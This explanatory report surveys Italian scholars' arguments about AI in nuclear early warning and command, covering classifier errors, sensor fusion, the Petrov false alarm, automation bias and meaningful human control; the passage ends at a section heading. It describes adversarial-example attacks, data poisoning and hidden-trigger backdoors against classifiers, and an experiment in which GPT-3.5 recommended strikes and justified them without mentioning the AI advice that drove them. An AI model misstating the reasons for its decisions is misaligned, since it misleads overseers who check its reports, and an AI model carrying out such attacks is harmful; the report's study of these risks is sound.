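# Diego Latella, Guglielmo Tamburrini and Gian Piero Siroli on AI in nuclear early warning and command

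## What did Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini write about AI and nuclear command?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, procedures and equipment through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide on a response and send orders to their nuclear forces. The United States is modernising its network, much of which dates from the Cold War, and official bodies there want artificial intelligence (AI) to perform some of its tasks. Diego Latella, Gian Piero Siroli and Guglielmo Tamburrini, three Italian scholars active in the scientists' disarmament movement, have warned against trusting present-day AI in this role without far more scrutiny. They wrote most of their warnings separately and with different emphases.

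Latella is a computer scientist. He received his degree from the University of Pisa in 1983 and came to the Italian National Research Council (CNR) in 1986, according to *Diego Latella*, a short biography in Scienza in rete. At ISTI, the council's computing institute in Pisa, he worked on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking that a program meets its specification. He signed a mailing-list message in June 2025 as a retired senior researcher (Latella 2025). Siroli is a particle physicist at the University of Bologna. He also works on computing and computer security for physics experiments at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and takes part in United Nations discussions of cyber conflict, according to the author notes in *Dai droni alle armi autonome* ("From drones to autonomous weapons"), edited by Farruggia (2023). Tamburrini is professor of the philosophy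 of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II.

Two organisations connect Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini. USPID, the Italian Union of Scientists for Disarmament, was founded in 1983 and promotes arms control on the basis of scientific understanding of military technology. Latella was its national secretary in 2019, and he and Tamburrini later sat on its scientific council. Archivio Disarmo, a research institute in Rome, publishes IRIAD Review, a journal on peace and conflict where Latella has published a book review. All three have written for the institute's projects.

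### How a warning becomes an order

The American system is the best documented. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that it contains more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. If someone launches a missile at the United States, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of its engines. Ground radars track the missile in flight, and aircraft with radars can fill gaps in the coverage. Software compares the readings with preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. The system raises an alert only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat.

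The alert then goes to command centres, including the National Military Command Center, where officers check it against other data. Decision-support software calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and sets out possible responses. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Once the president has decided, other software composes an authenticated message, and several independent channels carry it to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world reach the submarines, since most radio waves do not travel through seawater. Aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. China has a simpler and newer network than the United States, and India and Pakistan keep command closer to their political centres.

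Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, put the time from a missile's launch to its impact at typically less than 30 minutes. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts, mostly through space, at several kilometres per second, so it can travel between continents in about half an hour. A missile fired from a submarine closer to its target arrives sooner. Detection, confirmation and consultation all take up part of the flight time, so the person who decides has only the time that remains.

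Early warning matters so much because nuclear powers try to prevent an attack by making sure they could strike back, which strategists call a second strike. Submarines hidden at sea can probably survive an attack and respond later. Missiles in silos, bombers on runways and command posts may not survive, so a leader who wants to be certain of using them has to decide before the enemy's warheads land. At that point the only evidence of an attack comes from the early warning system. If the system misses a real attack, the country may lose part of its means of retaliation, while a false alarm may lead to a nuclear war started by mistake.

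### What the AI would do, and who proposed it

In early warning, the AI would mainly be a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "launch" and "no launch". Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini (2023), in *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("Characteristics, prospects and problems of artificial intelligence"), describe how people build one, using handwritten digits as their example. First, programmers write or acquire a procedure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They then train it on a large set of images, each labelled with the correct digit. The computer processes each image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot, and adjusts the parameters step by step to make a measure of its total error as small as possible. Next, the developers test the program on a separate set of examples, and if it does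 badly they go back to training or change the design. They use it on new data only after it has passed. The output can be a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The classifiers that matter most here are deep neural networks, which have very many parameters and contain no explicit rules that a person could read.

Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, responds to the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress and the executive branch appointed the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission asked the United States to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Tamburrini supports that recommendation but disagrees with a footnote saying that AI should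 assist in early warning, early launch detection and multi-sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors. The commission expected this to confirm what a single sensor had picked up and perhaps to eliminate false detections.

There is a reasonable case for the footnote. In *Nuclear weapons and the militarization of AI*, his slides for a conference at Castiglioncello, Tamburrini (2022) himself listed the benefits before the objections: greater reliability, less risk of accident, faster processing and more time for the people deciding. The idea still has support. Saltini and colleagues report that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), while insisting that human judgement would stay final in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

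### The texts, in order

Latella came to the subject through computer security. In January 2019 he lectured at a winter school of ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament and conflict. The reading list for the lecture, *Artificial Intelligence, Vulnerabilities, and Autonomous Weapons* (Latella 2019), opens with a paper on the hacking of Britain's Trident nuclear submarines. In 2021 he published an article in IRIAD Review whose title translates as "Computer security, nuclear weapons and strategic stability". The joint chapter of 2023 cites this article and several American government reports to support the claim that today's military systems are full of computer vulnerabilities and that there is no reason to expect future ones to be better. In a message to a mailing list, Latella urged computer scientists to take a more active part in the debate on AI, cyber operations and nuclear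 risk. Tamburrini has made the same appeal to AI researchers.

The 2023 chapter appears to be the only text by all three. It is the second chapter of Farruggia's book on drones and autonomous weapons, and it mostly introduces machine learning and its weaknesses. Siroli wrote the next chapter alone, on the vulnerabilities of information technology, and Tamburrini wrote two others on the ethical and diplomatic debates over autonomous weapons.

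Latella and colleagues discuss nuclear command only briefly, in the conclusions of their joint chapter. They write that armed forces are digitising the whole nuclear complex, from the supply of components to NC3 itself, and that the American modernisation programme may connect conventional command systems with nuclear ones. States now treat cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as military attacks, and might even consider a nuclear response. These developments make a crisis more uncertain, which raises the risk that a conflict escalates to nuclear war or that a nuclear war begins by mistake. Latella and colleagues expect AI to add to the confusion by a "not negligible" amount. They cite an example from the American analysts Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, in which an attacker who corrupts a system's training data could cause a sensor to classify a friend as an enemy or miss an enemy altogether.

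This chain is plausible, but the chapter supports its links mainly by citing other people's work, and it gives no estimate to support the judgement "not negligible". It does not discuss early warning. It does quote the US commission on other points, including its call for the Defense Department to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and its warning that facing AI-equipped adversaries without AI would invite disaster. Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini think this echoes views they consider dangerous. Their example is William Roper, then head of a Pentagon office for new capabilities, who thought the first days of a battle should be spent collecting data so that one's own learning systems would become smarter than the enemy's.

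The chapter says that machine learning can usefully support decisions, for instance by giving a rough idea of how to classify an object or a situation. But it calls relying on machine learning as the only basis for a decision "extremely risky", at least at the state of the art it describes. It argues on technical, ethical and legal grounds that machine learning is unfit for critical military functions, such as life-and-death decisions without meaningful human control. It also rejects the view, which it describes as common even among scientists, that AI can solve a problem nobody understands if it has enough data and computing power. It argues that dependable systems need sound engineering principles, whatever techniques they use.

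They cite three well-known computer scientists in support of this. David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, had called for research into making AI systems explainable and secure. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols (and whom the chapter misnames William), had published a column titled "AI Is Not an Excuse!". Peter Neumann, a specialist in the risks of computing, had written on how to make systems more trustworthy. Latella and colleagues are not hostile to AI as such, and call its study interesting, above all for well-defined civilian tasks.

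The chapter's description of AI as good only at narrow tasks is now dated. By 2025, according to Saltini and colleagues, American nuclear weapons laboratories were working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test general-purpose language models. The chapter's warning against using AI as the sole basis for a decision does not depend on that description, because a system with wide abilities can still be wrong in a particular case.

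More importantly, this warning does not settle the dispute with the commission. The commission wanted AI to assist humans, who would make the decisions, and did not propose it as the sole basis for anything. On a plain reading, the joint chapter allows for that. Someone who objects to AI even as an assistant in early warning would also need to show that its advice could be dangerous even though a person remains free to reject it.

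Tamburrini supplied one in his own 2023 chapter, which appeared in a volume of conference proceedings and developed the slides from the year before. About a third of the chapter concerns early warning. He argues that classifiers make rare but startling mistakes, that people cannot easily see why, and that the checking this requires may use up the time automation was supposed to save. The rest covers cyberattacks on nuclear systems and several other ways AI might unsettle deterrence, such as unmanned vessels that trail missile submarines. He concludes that the recommendation in the footnote "cannot be taken at face value" and needs a thorough critical assessment, but he does not call for a ban on AI in early warning.

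In 2025 USPID sent the United Nations Secretary-General its views on military AI, expressing "exceptionally grave concerns" about AI in NC3 and in the systems that support nuclear decisions. Its reasoning on early warning is very close to Tamburrini's. The submission lists no individual authors, so it is not evidence of what Latella or any other member wrote.

Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini appeared together again in September 2025, when each wrote a chapter of *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* ("The state of artificial intelligence in the military domain and the prospects for regulation"; Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025). Archivio Disarmo produced the report with USPID and with support from Italy's foreign ministry, which did not endorse its contents. Tamburrini wrote the first chapter, on human control over military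 AI. Siroli wrote the second, on technical vulnerabilities and strategic risks, with a short section on nuclear command. Latella wrote the third, on the security of military computer systems, which takes the United States as its case and ends with the connection between cyber risk, nuclear weapons and strategic stability. Alice Saltini, who is also first author on the NC3 account used above, wrote the chapter on AI in nuclear decision systems.

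The fullest recent statement of the early-warning argument is the 2026 chapter Tamburrini wrote with two international law scholars, Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Diego Mauri of the University of Palermo. They examine AI decision-support systems, which advise a person who formally keeps the decision, in nuclear early warning and in the Israeli army's reported use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza. They ask whether human control is meaningful in such cases, that is, whether the people in charge have the information, time and authority to judge the system's advice. They also discuss a legal question that Tamburrini had not raised in 2023, about the position of a state that uses force in self-defence because it believes, in good faith but wrongly, that it is under attack.

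## Why might an AI warning system report an attack that is not happening?

In early warning, a false positive is a report of an attack that is not happening. Tamburrini's argument that AI could produce one starts from how people build and test classifiers, and does not depend on secret details of any country's network. Most steps in the argument are uncontroversial. It is much less clear how often such errors would occur and whether other sensors or people would catch them.

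### Why good test results are not enough

A deep neural network learns to detect launches from examples, so its developers need a lot of sensor data on both launches and non-launches. Tamburrini points out that nuclear launch data are scarce. Missile tests and space launches supply some real examples, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. In his 2022 slides, he adds that representative non-launch data may be lacking too. Unusual events, such as an odd reflection, are the most likely to cause a false alarm, and a record of ordinary days may contain few of them.

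Developers can try to fill the gap with synthetic data, in this case simulated sensor readings. Tamburrini grants, for the sake of argument, that they might succeed. Siroli is more doubtful. In his chapter for Battistelli and colleagues, he writes that systems trained in simulated or controlled settings often perform unpredictably in complex real ones. Engineers call this brittleness, a tendency to fail when conditions differ from those of design or training. Siroli adds that bad weather, poor light and electromagnetic disturbance can all worsen performance, and that training data may underrepresent rare but critical situations. Simulated data won't fix this if its designers didn't think to include those situations.

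In their joint chapter, Latella and colleagues add that a classifier can become biased because its training examples do not represent the cases it will meet, because the examples are themselves distorted, or because it has had too little training. They cite a British medical school whose algorithm rejected qualified women and minority candidates after learning from the past decisions of a biased committee. They think good data are especially hard to get on the battlefield, because of the "fog of war". They also note that different algorithms can give quite different results on the same classification problem, so practitioners often try several before choosing one. Two models might both do well in tests but classify a strange reading differently, with only one treating it as a missile.

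Even if the tests go well, they measure accuracy as an average over many cases, and Amoroso and colleagues stress that no one can tell from this average what the system will do with a particular input. Very low error rates are also hard to establish. By a standard statistical rule, developers who want to be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in a million checks need about three million independent tests without an error. They could collect that many readings by running the new system silently beside the old one for a year or so, which would partly make up for the shortage of non-launch data. But successive readings of the same sky are not independent, and a quiet year contains no crisis and perhaps no freak reflection.

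A photo app that mislabels one picture in a million is excellent, but a warning system that reports missiles where there are none might start a nuclear war. Tamburrini infers that people would have to check the system's answers carefully. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, accepts the danger of a false positive and still favours AI as a tool to support human decisions. Tamburrini does not compare AI with the software now in use or with officers working without AI, though both also make mistakes. Tamburrini's argument therefore shows that an AI system could cause a false alarm, but not that AI would cause more false alarms than there are already.

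### The school bus, the turtle and the stop sign

Tamburrini also argues from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a machine misclassifies them, though a person usually would not. He cites three experiments, now between five and thirteen years old.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest change in each picture's pixel values that would make the network give a different, chosen answer. The search succeeded for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. In their best-known demonstration, they altered assorted pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". The pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, changed by about 0.0065 on average, so the altered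 pictures were hard to tell from the originals. One of the pictures showed a school bus, and both Tamburrini and the joint chapter use this example.

Early altered pictures often stopped fooling classifiers when the camera moved or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues addressed this by choosing an object's surface colours to work across many simulated viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle, a target they had picked at random, in 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. They also printed a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and it was in 59 of 100 photographs.

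In the third experiment, described in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) used a low-cost projector, a camera and a laptop to cast a computed pattern of light onto a real metal stop sign without touching it. A classifier then classified the sign as a speed limit of 30. Of 64 further attempts on four other objects, 31 worked, including all 16 on a cardigan but only 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. Tamburrini describes the change to the stop sign as hardly perceptible to human eyes. Gnanasambandam and colleagues more cautiously call such changes minimally perceptible and say that nobody can make the method unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough to work despite the projector's limits and the object's surface.

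A network that performs well can still fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person. The experiments are weaker evidence about accidents. Tamburrini writes, fairly, that adversarial methods show accidental misclassification is possible, but Szegedy and colleagues had to search for their failures, which they describe as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely find. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, changes crafted to cause errors fooled two networks every time, while random noise at least one and a half times as strong caused no errors in either.

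Missile warning also differs from classifying photographs, because satellites detect heat and radars detect echoes. To fool a satellite, an attacker would have to produce the right pattern of heat in the right place, probably without the access to the classifier that these experimenters mostly had. But a human check might work less well than the experiments suggest, because few people could see at once that raw infrared readings show sunlight and not a rocket engine, as they could recognise a school bus in a photograph. Amoroso and colleagues claim only that one "cannot presently exclude" errors of this sort in early warning, without saying how often they might occur. The underlying weakness remains despite the many defences researchers have proposed since 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) adds to the theory of why it exists.

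### Tampering with the inputs or the training data

Errors can be accidental, but someone can also cause one deliberately by changing the AI's input without altering the AI itself, as in the projector example. The joint chapter gives the everyday example of a spammer who learns to misspell words to get messages past a filter. Siroli is concerned that an attacker could create phantom threats by manipulating the algorithms that combine data from several sensors. He adds that the attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the target, and that a trick that works on one model may work on others in the same system.

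Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the examples from which the system learns so that it makes mistakes later. Latella and colleagues say this is a particular problem for systems that keep retraining on the data they receive in use, since an attacker can keep feeding them bad examples. Siroli describes a harder-to-find version, in which the system works normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because the testers would not know which pattern to try. Secrecy gives a government some protection, but Siroli warns that an attacker may corrupt a ready-made model or data set before the armed forces acquire it.

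Tamburrini writes that no patches exist for either kind of attack, because both exploit inherent weaknesses of deep learning. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise regards some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. Siroli, though, lists partial remedies, such as training models on examples of attacks, checking the data strictly, and having friendly teams attack the system regularly. These views are compatible if a "patch" means a complete fix. Neither Tamburrini nor Siroli estimates how much the partial remedies reduce the risk.

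### Would a second sensor catch the error?

The US commission hoped to remove false detections by combining several sensors. The following numbers, invented for this report, help show when this works.

Suppose a sensor checks for launches every 10 seconds and wrongly reports one in every million checks on average. It makes about 3.15 million checks a year, so it gives about 3.15 false alarms a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, and that the sensor would always detect one. The probability that any given alarm is real is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 3.15), or about 0.03%. Now suppose the system has a second sensor that is just as good, and sounds the alarm only if both report a launch at the same check.

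| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.15 | about 0.03% |
| Two sensors with fully independent errors | 0.00000315 | about 99.7% |
| Two sensors, where 1% of the first one's errors also fool the second | 0.0315 | about 3% |

If the errors are independent, the commission is right and the problem almost disappears. If the sensors share even 1% of their errors, a confirmed false alarm comes along about once every 32 years, and roughly 97% of confirmed alarms are false. For a confirmed alarm to be more likely real than not, the second sensor could share no more than about one in 3,000 of the first one's errors. (The example also leaves out a cost, which is that a rule requiring both sensors to agree will miss an attack that only one of them detects.)

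Errors from different kinds of sensor are probably close to independent. For example, clouds that reflect sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor do not give a radar echo like a missile's. But the United States already requires two independent sensor systems to agree before it raises an alert, so it has much of this benefit without neural networks. AI could reduce the independence, for instance if developers trained both classifiers on the same simulations or fed both streams of data into one program. Szegedy and colleagues tested two digit-reading networks of different sizes and found that images altered to fool one also fooled the other 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other. These percentages do not transfer to a satellite and a radar, because the alterations were deliberate and both networks read the same kind of image, but they are a reason not to assume that two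 models will make unrelated mistakes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where 30 nuclear and AI policy specialists counted early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI. They meant "classic" AI, which follows rules that people have written and which the United States already uses to combine early-warning data. Their judgement does not necessarily apply to neural networks, and the same report lists adversarial inputs, data poisoning and unfamiliar conditions among the known weaknesses of machine learning.

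The chance of a real attack also changes from day to day. If that chance were 1% on a day of severe crisis, an alarm from the single sensor in the example would be real about 54% of the time, compared with 0.03% on average. The readings might look the same in both cases, so someone has to know what is going on in the world to tell the cases apart.

### Petrov and the other false alarms

Tamburrini's example of someone using such knowledge is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On 26 September 1983 Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. Tensions were high. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded, and the satellites reported an American missile, then another, and eventually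 five. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, according to Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says he reported a false alarm, despite protocol and the pressure to act quickly.

Petrov was right that the alarm was false. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off cloud tops as a launch, and a program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. His superiors questioned him intensely and praised him at first, but later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. He thought the false alarm and the bugs discovered afterwards had embarrassed senior officers and scientists.

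Petrov later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Tamburrini calls this human common sense at its best, and contrasts it with AI, which he says responds badly when a situation falls outside narrow assumptions. The story supports him on one point, since Oko's designers had foreseen the problem of reflections and written a program to handle it, but the system still failed.

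But Oko was not modern AI, so its failure is weak evidence about neural networks in particular. One case also cannot show how often human judgement succeeds, and another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on. Common-sense reasoning may not even have decided the matter, since Petrov also told interviewers that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut and did not want to make a mistake. His rule about five missiles might be less safe today, because a limited attack could well begin with a handful of missiles. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, writes that Russia's repeated nuclear threats may indicate that it finds limited nuclear use increasingly attractive.

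Other false alarms complicate the lesson. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American screens show varying numbers of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked with the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. This supports the commission's faith in multiple sensors, but both faults arose in the computers that handled the warning data, where a second sensor gives no protection unless someone checks it directly. Petrov's rule would have suggested that the 1979 alarm was real, because the screens showed a massive attack. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a real rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and aides activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice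 had not reached the radar operators. Tamburrini's 2023 chapter uses only the Petrov case, and the joint chapter mentions no historical false alarm.

### Does AI still lack common sense?

In 2023 Tamburrini wrote that AI lacked common sense and that the more successful learning systems could not reason logically or causally. This claim is out of date when stated so broadly. By 2025 the Federation of American Scientists was describing models that solved advanced mathematical problems and complex programming tasks.

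A narrower version of Tamburrini's worry, about reliability, still applies. The Federation also warned that AI systems can behave in unexpected ways and often struggle when real conditions differ from those in training. A warning system has to interpret sensor data correctly millions of times in a row. A model's success at hard mathematics does not show that its error rate on that task would be anywhere near one in a million.

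The type of AI in the system also matters. A classifier trained only on infrared readings has no information about how wars begin, even if the best language models have common sense. Engineers could connect it to a language model that takes account of the political situation, but the result would be more complicated than the system Tamburrini criticised, and someone would have to test it. A 2026 language model would very probably identify five missiles as a strange way to start a war, if only because Petrov's words appear so often in its training data. It is harder to find out whether it would detect a similar oddity in an alarm that nobody has written about.

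## Would faster AI give leaders more time to decide?

A leader with less than half an hour to judge a warning of attack could use every minute that a faster system saves. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025), who writes for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, points out that AI in early warning can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data. This might give leaders longer to decide and to defuse the crisis. But Messmer says the benefit depends on a better understanding of the risks, especially false positives and the difficulty of knowing how a neural network reached its answer.

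Tamburrini and his 2026 co-authors also want leaders to have as much time as possible. They want this to be "quality" time, in which leaders can work out what is really happening and whether a nuclear response would be lawful, but they doubt that AI would provide it.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Tamburrini argued in 2023 that the time people spend checking an AI system's reports might offset the time the system saves. They have to check because even an accurate system can raise a false alarm, and checking takes longer when nobody can see why the system gave its answer. Amoroso and colleagues add that leaders could end up with less time than before.

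Neither text uses a formula, but the argument amounts to this (a reconstruction):

net gain = processing time saved − additional verification time

Suppose an AI system identifies a launch 3 minutes sooner than the current system does, but officers then spend 5 more minutes checking than they do now. Leaders would have 2 minutes less to decide.

The second term includes only additional checking time, because officers already check warnings, as they did in 1979 and 1980 when they consulted the satellites and radars directly. If a check takes 5 minutes with or without AI, the second term is zero and leaders keep all 3 minutes. Checks can also overlap with other work. If officers do 4 of the 5 extra minutes of checking while they are waiting for a radar to confirm the satellites' report anyway, the checking delays the leader by only 1 minute and the net gain is 2 minutes. AI might also speed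 up the checks, which would make the second term negative.

A government could also keep the present system running beside the new one. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, recommends this kind of redundancy. The present system's warning would still arrive when it does now, and leaders would lose time only if the AI's answer distracted officers or contradicted the present system.

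However, there may be little processing time to save. Software already compares the sensor readings with thresholds, and much of the half hour goes on human consultation and on waiting for the missile to come into view. A radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon, however fast its computer is. AI might save more time by finding signs of launch preparations in satellite images before a launch, a use that Saltini mentions. Amoroso and colleagues mention it too, but their argument about time deals only with detecting launches.

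Neither Messmer nor Tamburrini estimates how much time AI would save or how much time officers would spend checking its output. The argument shows that faster AI would not necessarily give leaders more time. To show that leaders would probably lose time, someone would have to measure how long officers take to check real or simulated alarms with and without the AI.

### Why opacity might slow the check

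Tamburrini expects checks to be slow because machines and people often use different features to classify the same thing. A person recognizes a cat in a picture by the arrangement of its whiskers, ears, nose and tail, while a neural network may rely on scattered patches and pixels that mean nothing to a person. Even a complete list of what influenced the network's answer might not help someone judge whether the answer was right. Tamburrini thinks officers need an explanation in human terms to catch the machine's odd mistakes, and he described producing such explanations as a formidable research problem.

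But checking an answer does not always require understanding how the machine reached it. An officer can check a missile warning against another sensor, and the officers of 1979 and 1980 did not need to know what had gone wrong in the computers to dismiss the alarms. Amoroso and colleagues write only that verification "may require" some understanding of the system's reasons. That understanding is most needed when there is no independent evidence yet, for instance in the first minutes of a missile's flight, before radar can detect it.

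Recent research on interpretability, or what happens inside a network, has probably not helped much with decisions made in minutes. Saltini reports that the models that perform best are the hardest to interpret, and that no technique makes a large model transparent without some loss of performance. Even if that improves, it would mainly help engineers, who could spend months before a system enters service finding out which features it relies on. Their work might reduce how much checking officers need to do later. But an officer facing an alarm needs to know whether that particular alarm is right, and a long technical explanation would add to what the officer has to read. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also note that oversimplified or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

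### Automation bias

Leaders could keep all the time AI saves if they didn't check its output. People under pressure may skip the check without meaning to because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. Someone who does this is still formally "in the loop" but only rubber-stamps the machine's proposals.

Amoroso and colleagues offer several explanations. The machine's answer is in front of the officer, while the reasons to doubt it take effort to find or remember. Seeing the answer also keeps the officer's later judgements closer to it than they would otherwise be. And the incentives favour following the system, because an officer who wrongly overrides it will take the blame personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI warned in June 2025 that opaque recommendations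 can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

A more accurate system can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of studies which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A nuclear warning system might go for years without an obvious mistake, and the officers using it would have little reason to stay suspicious.

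Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey experiment that put 113 people in roughly Petrov's position. They read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw only the indicators. A second group also saw risk assessments that Tao had written but that they believed came from a military AI. These assessments were reliable in the first four crises. A third group also saw assessments, but with one glaring mistake during those four crises. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the assessments put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

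Of those whose AI had been reliable, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen their AI fail. With 113 participants, these percentages work out at 11 people of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The effect is large, but it depends on the choices of a few people in a single scenario. Tao points out that 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants might have deferred to any confident adviser. Real officers would have far more at stake, which could make them more careful, but they would also be under more stress and might have trusted the system for years.

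In a second experiment, Tao gave the same survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each model ten times in each condition, for 60 runs in all. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs of ten and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 justified the decision by calling the indicators high-risk and did not mention the AI's advice. Anyone who used that explanation to check the decision would have been misled. The result is also a reason for caution about using one AI to check another, at least if the second is shown the first one's answer.

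Military training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those trials include many in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

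So the cadets made this error about half as often. The experiment did not involve nuclear weapons. West Point also selects its cadets, so training alone may not explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues could not test the opposite failure, in which people miss something because the machine gave no alert, which in early warning would mean missing a real attack.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. The true rate is probably lower, because they counted everyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice. Judging by the number of trials, these seem to include people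 who had agreed with the AI from the start.

Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, where people played through a simulated nuclear crisis several times. Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it did not. This evidence comes from discussions at one workshop, and Pogrebna and Paul did not set out to measure the effect. But if leaders in a real crisis behaved this way, a false alarm would be most convincing to those who already expected an attack.

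Amoroso and colleagues distinguish the time pressure in nuclear warning, which is inherent because the missile's flight time sets the limit, from pressure that commanders create. Their example of the second kind is Israel's reported use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. According to press investigations in +972 Magazine and Local Call, the number of proposed targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, superiors judged staff by how many they approved, and some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. If commanders do create the pressure, they can remove it by slowing the work down, which isn't possible in nuclear warning.

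### Extending meaningful human control

The debate on human control of military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Amoroso and colleagues start from the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross on those weapons. The Committee wants people to be able to judge whether a weapon will be limited to lawful targets, and to intervene if necessary. Amoroso and colleagues propose a parallel requirement for systems that only give advice. The people who decide must be in a position to:

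- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter the system's information and advice.

Latella, Tamburrini and Siroli want people to act as a fail-safe by catching errors that the machine cannot. A person who lacks the time or information to do this provides only a "façade" of control.

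Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures. First, designers should fit the system to human cognition. It should produce output that people can interpret, avoid flooding them with irrelevant information, warn them where they are likely to rely on it too much, and slow them down at high-stakes decisions. Second, governments should define who is responsible for what along the chain of command, from the system's design to its use. Third, training should teach people to be sceptical of the system as well as how to operate it. They would prefer to put these measures in a treaty, or failing that, in national military manuals.

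Tao's experiment gives some support to the third measure, since participants who had seen one AI failure launched about as rarely as those who had no AI. But it did not test whether they would have dismissed a correct warning that the other indicators did not obviously support. Training that makes officers distrust every alarm would defeat the purpose of the system.

The first measure is hard to apply to nuclear warning. A pause that makes people think uses up the minutes AI was supposed to save, so designers would have to show that the pause improves decisions enough to be worth the delay. A leader with ten minutes to judge a warning from today's system may not meet the requirement as a whole either. In that case, the problem would lie partly in any plan that requires a decision before the warheads land, and removing the AI would not solve it.

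### A state that wrongly believes it is under attack

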